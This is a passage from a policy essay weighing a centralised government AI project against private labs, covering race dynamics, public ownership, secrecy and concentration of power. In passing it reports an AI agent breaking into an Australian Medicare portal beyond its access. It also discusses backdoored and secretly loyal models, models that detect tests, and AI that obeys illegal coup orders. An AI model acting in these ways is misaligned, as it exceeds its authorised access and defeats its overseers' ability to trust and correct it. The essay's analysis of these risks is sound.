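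How much faster China could go is unclear. In an interview quoted by Hyperdimensional, the chip analyst Dylan Patel suggested that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and collect its scattered chips there. But a shortage of advanced chips might limit the gain. Although Beijing has more power over companies than Washington does, the Cairo Review argues that it probably wouldn't want to take over its labs, because a seized lab could lose its best researchers and work more slowly. The Review predicts that Beijing will keep steering private firms instead.

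A government with a bigger lead might also not use it to pause. Aschenbrenner's plan requires leaders to stop when they are closest to winning, but Forethought points out that a government which had justified a centralised project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

### Why a rival might steal the model or attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions behind the race but argue that they make racing a bad idea. The first is that the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over all others, even those with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. If both are true, China would see a successful American project as a threat to its survival. It would try to steal the model and might attack if it couldn't.

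They see only three ways out, each with a problem. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the US would have no reason to race either. The US might keep its progress secret, but a rival could notice the electricity use. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* adds that a rival could also follow the movements of well-known researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the US would have no lead to use for safety work.

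*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation might deter it from trying. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and power supplies. A centralised project with a few very large sites would be easier to hit than many companies with sites across the country.

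Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, told Lawfare that a plan to race ahead would not be robust, because neither country could count on a substantial lead. He and his co-authors still want the government involved. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025) dismisses attempts to keep governments out of AI, and a shorter version in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, calls for the US to threaten retaliation against any rival's superintelligence project. A government might need its own AI experts to make that threat, but it wouldn't need to build the most capable model.

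An attack is far from certain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the US or China starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, because waiting could then seem more dangerous than attacking.

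These replies work best against people who believe, as Aschenbrenner did, that the first superintelligence could defeat any army. They are much weaker against a government that only wants good models for its armed forces, since a modest military advantage wouldn't give China a reason to risk a nuclear war. But such a government also has less reason to centralise everything.

### Is racing ever the rational choice?

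Katzke and Futerman give an example in which building superintelligence looks rational for the US. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. If it cares only about national survival, it would build the system. But if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese system to 5%, it should hold back.

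They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to. Their illustrative payoffs are below; higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

If China holds back, the US gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the US gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. With these payoffs, the US should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too.

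The conclusion depends heavily on valuing winning alone at only 2. Katzke and Futerman chose a low value because they think winning would probably bring a war, a loss of control or the end of democracy at home. If American leaders put the value at 9, they would need to be more than 50% confident that China would hold back before holding back themselves. At any value above 10, they would race whatever China did, and an agreement that left the payoffs unchanged would fail. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved will therefore disagree with Katzke and Futerman however good the inspections are.

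Inspections would be possible as long as frontier training needs enormous data centres. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms could eventually allow people to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so an agreement might only delay its development.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Its government doesn't obviously talk or behave in public as if it were, and neither China nor the US has imposed secrecy like that of the early nuclear age. The US has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do in an all-out race. Harris and Harris disagree, and point to Chinese infrastructure plans worth about $250 billion after adjusting for lower prices in China. But a country would also build data centres if it only wanted AI in its factories and offices. The public evidence is too weak to justify a centralised project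 that could itself start the race.

### Should voters control AI and share the profits?

The democratic argument for public ownership is that voters can't remove the head of an AI company, even if its decisions affect their jobs and safety. Sam Altman became an unexpected supporter when he said it might be better for the government to build AGI, although one of the journalists Futurism quotes took him to oppose a government takeover for now. Altman also has a commercial interest in how the question is settled.

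Spencer Ackerman makes the case more aggressively. Some readers of his original column thought he wanted to bail out the companies, much as France had paid owners heavily in its 1980s nationalisations. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing. He calls the matter "a sovereignty question" because a few people control a technology that their own employees think could kill everyone, and the public can't see inside their labs. One of his examples is a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

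If such warnings are even partly sincere, leaving the decision to the companies is hard to defend. Ackerman also notes that the public can't tell whether the warnings are sincere or meant to raise the companies' value. That is a good argument for inspecting the labs and, if necessary, stopping them, but a weaker one for owning them, since moving the researcher to a government department would not by itself lower his 10% estimate.

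Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. But the Act's priority orders don't transfer ownership, and any takeover would still require fair payment. He also worries that AI is becoming part of the security state, but a takeover through a defence law would probably put the Pentagon or an intelligence agency in charge.

Senator Bernie Sanders has a less drastic plan. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026) reported that he wants a one-time tax, paid in shares, that would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. The fund would first pay dividends to all Americans and later support healthcare, education and housing. The government would also get board seats and could block decisions it thought would harm citizens. Sanders argues that the public has a claim because companies trained their models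 on its books, art, conversations and code.

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) objects that every invention builds on earlier ones, and that this doesn't make the public the owner of each new company. That answers the claim about training data fairly well, but a government can justify taxing AI companies without showing that they owe the public for their data. Most taxes rest on the simpler idea that people who profit from a society should help to pay for it.

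Adam Thierer argues more broadly against public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks markets find good ideas because many firms try different ones and the bad ones fail. If the government owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms to support, which technical methods to develop and which uses to allow. He expects them to make worse choices than markets would, and sees a danger to free speech when politicians control a technology that people use to find and share information. He rejects partial public ownership for the same reasons.

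Judge Lin's finding that the government punished Anthropic for its criticism supports part of Thierer's case, because a government that owned the company could have replaced its managers. But the case is less convincing on catastrophic risk. Competition can reveal which chatbot people prefer by letting the others fail, whereas finding unsafe models the same way could kill thousands of people.

Thierer's alternatives, broad taxes and general regulation, fit the aim of sharing gains quite well. The federal corporate tax already takes 21% of a company's taxable profits, about as much as the owner of a fifth of the shares could claim, and it gives officials no control over what the company builds. Congress could raise the rate or tax unusually high profits. A government frontier lab would have gains to share only if it earned more than it cost, and it would earn nothing without customers.

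### A public lab that competes with companies

Sharing control is a better reason for a public lab, and it doesn't require a centralised project. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal argue that depending on a few lightly regulated companies is itself a security risk. They propose publicly owned data centres, datasets and models alongside private ones. The government would also regulate AI companies somewhat like utilities. The National AI Research Resource, a small US scheme, already gives researchers computing power, but Sitaraman and Pascal consider it too limited and too dependent on companies.

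Supporters of a government lab emphasize hiring most. Federal agencies have for years paid contractors to build their software, sometimes with poor results, such as the failed launch of the government's health insurance website in 2013. People who can build AI models can also tell when a supplier is overcharging or exaggerating. A public lab wouldn't need the world's best model to provide this benefit, so it could cost much less than one that matched Anthropic.

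A competing lab would avoid some problems of a centralised project and make others worse.

| Concern | Centralised project | Public lab that competes with companies |
|---|---|---|
| Race between domestic companies | Ends it, though teams inside the project may still compete | Adds another competitor |
| Theft of weights | One large target | One more target; with five independent risks of 20%, the chance of at least one theft rises from 59% to 67% |
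| China's response | Likely to be strong | Probably weaker, if the lab doesn't claim to be racing |
| Bureaucracy | Slows all frontier development | Slows only the public lab |
| Loss of competing ideas | Serious | Small, unless the state favours its own lab |
| Political interference | Affects every frontier model | Affects one model, and people can use another |
| Concentration of power | High | Lower, because companies keep their own models |

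Thierer's objections about innovation and political control are therefore much stronger against a centralised project, but some would still apply to a competing lab. Politicians could keep funding it after it had failed, and a government that also regulated AI companies might protect its own lab from their competition. A published budget and a separate regulator would help with both problems.

A government lab that competes with private companies also can't deliver the main benefits that supporters of centralisation want. Adding a competitor doesn't slow a race, and the government would still need rules to prevent the companies from making an unsafe release. If those rules worked, they would also remove much of the reason for a centralised project.

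Forethought suggests an intermediate design in which a single project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Companies would still compete on products, but not on the first stage of training, which is the most expensive and possibly the most dangerous. Another option is to keep several private projects but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model.

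## What secrecy would do to safety and public oversight

A centralised project would probably work in secret, because keeping the weights from spies is one of the main reasons to centralise. Some of this secrecy would make the project safer. But secrecy would also hide mistakes from people who could correct them, including the project's own staff.

### How a secret project controls information

US officials classify a document according to the damage a leak could do. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reprints a presidential order that reserves the highest level, Top Secret, for information whose leak could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The two lower levels, Secret and Confidential, cover less serious damage. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) kept these levels but also said that the country's progress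 depends on the free flow of information. It forbade officials to classify anything just to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment.

US classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The government therefore can't normally classify a company's research, but it could classify everything a state lab did from its first day.

A clearance means investigators think a person can keep secrets. To see a particular secret, the holder also needs a work-related reason, known as a need to know. The most sensitive programmes divide their work into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access. In a frontier lab, one compartment might hold the training methods and another the results of biological-weapons tests, and two colleagues with the same clearance might not be allowed to discuss their work with each other. People with this kind of access usually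 have to submit anything they later write about the work for review before publishing it.

| Measure | Mistake it prevents | Mistake it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Someone publishes the weights or instructions for making a pathogen | Officials mark a failed safety test secret because it is embarrassing |
| Clearances | The lab hires a spy, or someone a spy could blackmail | The few cleared experts all overlook the same problem |
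| Compartments | One traitor takes everything | The people who use a model never hear about a test it failed |
| Limits on publication | A rival copies a training method | Nobody outside repeats the experiment and finds the error in it |
| Limits on foreign staff | A foreign government threatens an employee's family at home | The lab turns away the specialist who would have spotted a flaw |

An official who is unsure whether to classify a document has good reason to choose secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) describes criminal, civil and administrative penalties for revealing secrets. The Obama administration's order required yearly training in how to avoid classifying too much, but classifying something unnecessarily rarely ends anyone's career. Physics Today noted in 1995 that the Clinton administration, which boasted about its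 openness, classified more documents in its first two years than it declassified.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and separated uranium-235, the explosive kind of uranium, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that the Army wanted to keep all knowledge of the bomb at Los Alamos. Most people at Oak Ridge didn't know what they were making. They also kept getting a measurement wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting them. He saw workers wheeling around a large bottle of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

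The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and was sure the plant would never hold that much purified material. It didn't know that water slows neutrons down, which makes them much better at splitting uranium. In water, perhaps a hundredth of that amount could start a chain reaction, and the radiation could kill people nearby.

Feynman then toured the plant and found more danger than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Putting cadmium in the liquids to absorb neutrons and keeping the boxes further apart was a fairly simple solution. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics. Feynman said they couldn't follow the rules without understanding them, and the colonel let him explain everything. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and engineers redesigned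 the plants.

Feynman told this story about 30 years later to entertain an audience, and he is its hero. He probably exaggerates when he says the plant would have blown up, because uranium that collects by accident usually releases a burst of radiation and heat without exploding like a bomb. But the danger was real. In 1958, when the staff at Oak Ridge by then knew the physics, uranium solution collected in a drum and exposed eight workers to high doses of radiation.

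Nobody at Oak Ridge recognized the danger in how the plant stored its uranium, because the people storing it had never heard of slow neutrons and the people who understood slow neutrons had never seen the storage. An AI project could make a similar mistake if the team testing a model for deception was not allowed to know what the training team had rewarded.

Compartments do limit what a spy can take. Scientists inside Los Alamos could discuss the whole design with each other, which sped up their work but also helped one of them, Klaus Fuchs, pass the design to the Soviet Union.

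Strict rules can also fail because people get tired of following them. After the war, the man who reviewed Los Alamos documents for release grew tired of walking to the guarded vault, so he kept copies of everything in nine filing cabinets outside it. Feynman opened one by guessing that its combination was a famous mathematical constant, then found that the same combination opened the other eight.

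### What the Atomic Energy Commission hid

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories. Some people see it as a model for AI, with the government owning the infrastructure and companies operating it. OODA Loop's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* summarises an opinion piece that rejects this model because the AEC put weapons ahead of cheap electricity. The commission's handling of its secrets is a better objection.

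Doctors working for the Manhattan Project had injected hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body gets rid of it. In December 1946, the project's former deputy medical director recommended releasing a report on two of these patients because he thought the rules allowed it. His recommendation was dropped after officials from the Atomic Energy Commission arrived, according to a Department of Energy history of the experiments. A 1947 memo, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), told staff to classify papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

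In the 1990s a presidential inquiry, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), found that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had told the public it kept secrets only for national security. But the AEC also kept secret a rule meant to protect patients. In 1947 it required informed consent for some research, but evidently sent the rule to very few of its own researchers.

ACHRE also found that some secrecy was justified, and that after about 1950 officials rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people. It concluded that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more harm than the radiation, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). That comparison is hard to check because lost trust, unlike cancer cases, can't be counted.

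Another problem was that Congress had told the AEC in 1954 both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to the NRC's *History*. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, later took over the safety work.) During the 1960s more and more critics said that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the location of plants were too weak. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs, the NRC writes. That October President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, and its two successors began work on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). The NRC (2014) says this separation made oversight of the industry credible, though it is not a neutral judge of its own creation.

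The critics could attack the reactor rules because the commercial programme was largely public, and Congress changed the system after 20 years. The full record of the human experiments took almost 50 years to come out. A department that ran a frontier lab while setting the safety rules for AI companies would have the same conflict of interest as the AEC, and if the lab were secret, outsiders would find it much harder to object.

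### How secrecy delayed the response at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that workers had removed a clogged filter without replacing it, and that the machines ran for several hours. At least 66 people died, according to *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016).

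Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Posters warned people not to eat uninspected meat, and officials burned meat at highway checkpoints. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on 2 April. Local doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April.

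The delay may have killed people. Meselson and colleagues list 66 people who died, and 27 of them fell ill on or after 12 April, at least ten days after the leak. Antibiotics can prevent inhaled anthrax if people take them in time, so an immediate warning might have saved many of the 27. Health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated most of the 59,000 people they considered eligible in the worst-hit district. But they could have found the people at greatest risk much sooner if someone had told them about the leak and they had checked the wind direction. It isn't clear how soon the military knew about the leak.

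Foreign experts also struggled to find out what had happened. US intelligence had satellite images and intercepted signals that showed signs of an accident, such as roadblocks and decontamination trucks. The CIA asked Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine its case, and he doubted it. In 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". He changed his mind only after he could visit the city in 1992 and 1993, according to Wampler and Blanton (2001) in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him too.

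### How AI differs from uranium and anthrax

Scientists at Los Alamos already knew how to solve Oak Ridge's safety problem, so Feynman only had to explain it. Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable AI model is safe, so sharing everything inside a project wouldn't remove the danger. It would probably still help, because more people would be looking for problems. An AI lab's staff would also know far more about what they were making than the workers at Oak Ridge did.

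The laboratory in Sverdlovsk was part of a biological weapons programme that broke a treaty, in a dictatorship that controlled the press. An American AI project with a public budget would have less reason to lie and would face more questions from journalists. But doctors can find evidence of anthrax in a victim's lungs years later, while the best evidence of an AI accident might be computer logs that only the lab holds.

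Another difference is that a spy who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it, while a spy who learned the design of an atomic bomb still had to get the uranium, which took a huge industrial effort. This is a good reason to protect the weights even more carefully than a bomb design.

### What a lab should keep secret

Weights are the easiest case, because outsiders can test a model without having a copy of it.

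A lab should also withhold instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, even if a model produced them during a safety test. Software flaws are different because the company that makes the software can fix them. Security researchers often tell the company first and publish the details about 90 days later, which gives the company a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly. A state lab might want to keep some flaws secret so that the state's spies can use them, which would leave everyone who uses the software at risk.

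Whether to publish training methods is a harder question. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded his colleagues in New York not to publish their finding that very pure graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected the material and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Their mistake was probably not the main reason Germany failed to build a bomb, but publishing the finding could have corrected it.

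AI methods seem harder to hide for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model with similar results in mathematics and programming, and described its method. A few months could still matter in a close race. According to ACHRE, a government committee advised shortly before the AEC began work that the nation would benefit from releasing most secrets within years, not decades. Secrecy about a training method should probably expire even sooner, and someone other than the method's inventor should have to justify extending it.

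### Company secrecy and the Medicare breach

Companies also keep secrets, so a state project should be compared with them, not with an open university laboratory. Companies often use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, when outsiders usually can't test them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that harm can happen before release, because a model may escape control during training or employees may misuse it.

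A 2026 breach in Australia shows how late a warning can come. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it.

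The company sent the warning to an address for tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The agent had read some internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents.

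A US government lab might have told Australia about the breach sooner, because the two countries' security services work closely together. But it could have done so privately and asked the Australian government to keep the breach secret. The government might have agreed, since emails it later released show that its staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

OpenAI at least had to answer for it in public. Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October and apologised, although Sam Altman declined to appear. Kwon promised that the company would report future breaches immediately and supported a law requiring this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Australia can impose such a law on a company that wants to do business there, but it has much less power over a US government laboratory.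 The US government could refuse to send anyone to a hearing and could classify the logs.

Company secrecy is therefore a serious problem, but governments can reduce it with reporting laws. A government that won't pass these laws for companies seems unlikely to impose stricter ones on its own secret lab.

### What a secret frontier lab could publish

A project could publish many of its safety findings without giving away its model.

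| Finding | What it could publish | What it should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The model can help make a biological weapon | That the model failed the test, and what the lab did next | The questions and answers |
| The model finds serious software flaws | How many it found and, after repairs, the details | Flaws that the makers haven't fixed |
| The model deceives its testers | The experiment, ideally repeated on an openly released model | The secret model's design |
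| A training method makes models safer | The method and its failures | Any part that would greatly speed up a rival |
| An agent breaks into an outside computer | What happened and whom it affected, once the victims know | Details that would help someone repeat the attack |

People will argue most about whether to keep safety methods secret, because methods that make models safer can also make them more capable. Researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. A cautious censor could cite this example to justify blocking most alignment papers. Other labs would then have to solve the same safety problems again or, more likely, release models without solving them.

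The choice of reviewer matters as much as the rules. If the reviewer works for the head of the project, embarrassing findings will probably stay secret, as they did at the AEC. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of civilian technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or block major decisions. The same board could handle disputes over publication and set a deadline for each decision, so that officials couldn't block a paper by never reviewing it.

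A project could also make it harder to rewrite the record later by publishing a hash of its secret test plan before a test. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the text, and changing even one word would produce a different code. When the plan became public years later, anyone could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. The lab could still lie in the original plan, but it would have to do so before knowing the result.

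### Why outsiders might not believe the lab

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's engineers to present a safety case before each major step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under US rules for nuclear reactors, for example, a large core meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable number for a very advanced AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that engineers may be unable to make a convincing safety case, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

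Inspectors with security clearances could check the secret evidence on behalf of Congress and the public. They would need to work for someone other than the lab, have access to every compartment and be free to publish their conclusion even when they can't publish their reasons. If the lab's data centres had no connection to outside networks, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, inspectors would also have to go there in person. Employees would need a protected way to contact them. The public would still have to trust the inspectors, but that is easier than trusting a lab to judge itself.

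A rival state would be harder to convince. China would have no reason to trust inspectors chosen by Washington, and Washington wouldn't let Chinese inspectors copy the weights. The two governments could together build a test computer that runs the model and reports only whether it passed. Nuclear experts have designed similar equipment to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing how it is built. But China would also need to know that the tested model was the one the US used, and that it hadn't detected the test and behaved better than usual.

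Even a perfect alignment test might not reassure China. An aligned American military model would reliably do what American commanders wanted, which could include attacking Chinese computers. China would probably care more about what the US planned to do with the model than about whether the model obeyed.

Limits on the size of training runs would be easier to check than claims about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a separate team to develop ways of verifying an international agreement, including controls built into AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips at a site, and satellites could detect heat from its cooling equipment. If a large data centre stayed cold for six months, that would be good evidence that it wasn't training anything, though the work could have moved elsewhere. Satellite images alone could not settle the cause of the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, and scientists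 had to visit the site, so an agreement would also need inspections on the ground.

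## How a government lab could concentrate power, and what could limit it

The leaders of a government frontier lab could use its models to gain power over their own country. This would be easiest in a centralised project, because nobody outside it would have a comparable model. Forethought, though very unsure, thinks a single Western AGI project would probably be a mistake for this reason. Companies can concentrate power too, so the decision whether to build a state lab depends on how much danger it would add.

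### What changes when rival projects disappear

If an AI company secretly trained its models to favour its chief executive, engineers at rival companies would have the skills to notice and a commercial reason to tell people. A centralised project would employ most of those engineers or leave them without a frontier model to work on. Academics and journalists could still investigate, but they would know much less about how the model worked.

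The public would probably get weaker models too. Companies that compete for customers have a strong reason to sell better models sooner and more cheaply. A sole project wouldn't, so it could keep its best model for the state and sell an older one, or nothing. If the better model could plan an election campaign or find loopholes in the constitution, opposition parties and courts would have to resist a government that had better tools than they did.

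The project would also grow closer to the head of government. As Forethought points out, a president can follow one project more closely than five companies. The project would gain access to the state's money and intelligence files, and its director would owe the job to the president. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 and sue when the government punished it, but a project director who refused would probably be fired.

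### AI that replaces people who could refuse an order

A coup is an illegal seizure of power, usually by soldiers or by a leader already in office. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in established democracies, where soldiers mostly stay loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same.

South Korea came close to an exception. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building, and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law.

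An army of robots and drones might carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse. Forethought worries that a head of state, who is often also commander-in-chief, would have a legitimate reason to want military AI to obey his orders. Developers might train the AI to follow both the law and the commander without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. In a war or another emergency, they would have little time to decide.

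Replacing commanders with AI could make an illegal order more likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the order succeeds only if ten commanders all obey it, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If copies of one AI system with the same 90% chance replace them, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the order's chance of success is near 90%. The real difference would be smaller because commanders influence each other. But a system that obeyed illegal orders only 1% of the time would be much safer than the ten commanders.

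A leader wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

The need for civil servants is a less obvious limit on a leader's power. Governments often have legal powers, such as examining every tax return in detail, that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With enough AI workers, a leader could examine the returns of every opposition donor and ignore those of his friends. Some of these steps might be legal, and none would look like a coup on its own.

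The lab's engineers can also refuse orders or tell a journalist. If AI took over most AI research, the director could run the lab with a handful of staff, and far fewer people would see what it was doing.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all this would require AI much more capable than the models of the time. Models have since become much better at hacking, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, but no country has replaced its soldiers or most of its civil servants with AI.

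### A model with a hidden loyalty

A model could also secretly serve one person. A simple version is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain marker on the battlefield and then fails to attack.

A secret loyalty is more flexible. The model would look for chances to help one person or group while appearing to work normally, so testers couldn't simply search for a trigger. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with a limited loyalty of this kind, built to find out how well auditors could detect it.

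Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are most likely to build a secret loyalty into a model. The loyalty could then spread to later models, because developers increasingly use one model to help build the next. When an army tests a model before buying it, the loyalty could already be several model generations old.

A centralised project would make a hidden loyalty in an AI model harder to find. Only the project would have the expertise to look for it, and the models helping it search might share that loyalty. Every ministry and military unit would also depend on the same developer. If there were several developers of similar ability, a government could use one company's model to monitor another's.

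According to *AI Integrity*, such attacks are unlikely at current capability levels, partly because the US and China are not in an urgent race to AGI. A government that founded a centralised project to beat China would weaken that reason. For now, tampering with a leading model also takes a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice, as long as other people are still working on the model.

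### How much danger would a state lab add?

The head of a company could do many of these things, for instance by demanding a version of an unreleased model without safeguards. Company boards are not always much of a check. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman but had to take him back when the staff rebelled. A company that had replaced its staff with AI could have ignored their objections.

There is a serious argument that elected control would be safer. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AI improved itself so quickly that the first developer of AGI could dominate every other country. Nobody designed company boards to govern that much power. A private AGI would by default obey the chief executive or, at best, the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society, whereas voters can at least remove a president. The government would also probably seize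 such a company before it became too strong, and a project seized in a panic would be worse than a planned one.

Forethought holds this view weakly and says it covers only one consideration among many. The best objection, from the same paper, is that a company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because its government has police and an army and can take control of the company. In June 2026, a single export order made Anthropic switch off two models. Nobody inside a country has that kind of power over its government, and elections are a good check only as long as the government keeps holding fair ones.

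A public lab that competed with companies would add fairly little danger. It would give the government a model whose developer couldn't forbid any use of it, but the government can already look for a company that accepts its terms. A centralised project would add much more danger, because it would put the country's best AI and its armed forces under the same leader.

Rising training costs could leave only one company developing frontier AI, even without state involvement. Centralisation would then add less to the concentration of power. But Forethought doubts that costs alone would leave only one developer. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two developers could split the revenue equally and both still make a profit.

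### Can a strong project be made to keep its rules?

Supporters of a centralised project can write rules against all these abuses, such as a legal ban on the project paying for political advertising, buying shares in media companies or lobbying politicians. Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring such rules once it was powerful. A company that shuts out its customers loses money to its rivals, but a sole project would have no rivals, so it would lose nothing by breaking the rules unless someone enforced them.

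Recent American experience supports this objection. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Forethought argues that even a rule that a determined leader could remove would stop some leaders, because many would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Other powerful people would also defend a rule that protected them. A rule that hardly slows the work is harder to abolish, because the leader can't easily claim that it is holding the country back.

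This reply is convincing about an ordinary ambitious politician, but much less so about someone who has already decided to take over. A control that somebody else physically holds, such as a switch or part of a password, protects against such a person better than a promise does.

### The seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralised American project, mainly to prevent accidents and misuse. Her report does not cover the concentration of power, but some of the features would also make a power grab harder.

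| Feature | How it would work | What it could stop | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Technical teams report at fixed intervals, after large increases in compute and when a model shows a listed ability | A few people hiding how capable a model is | Most reports go to the leaders, who may be the problem |
| Pause rules | Any technical employee can halt a training run | Further training of a model that staff think someone has corrupted | Few people may be left to use the power |
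| Board | Independent experts approve or block large training runs and new internal uses | A director who acts alone | The president might dismiss its members |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks that people follow the rules, and another estimates the danger | Skipped tests and hidden results | Auditors may be unable to detect a secret loyalty |
| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks foreign AI and plans for crises, including a coup inside the project | Leaders exaggerating a foreign threat to get rid of rules | The plan may rely on an army that uses the project's models |
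| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check international limits on AI | Secret training runs | It doesn't control how people use a finished model |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits how much authority AI researchers get and how much they speed up the work | A director replacing the staff too quickly for anyone to review | A race with China would create pressure to raise the limit |

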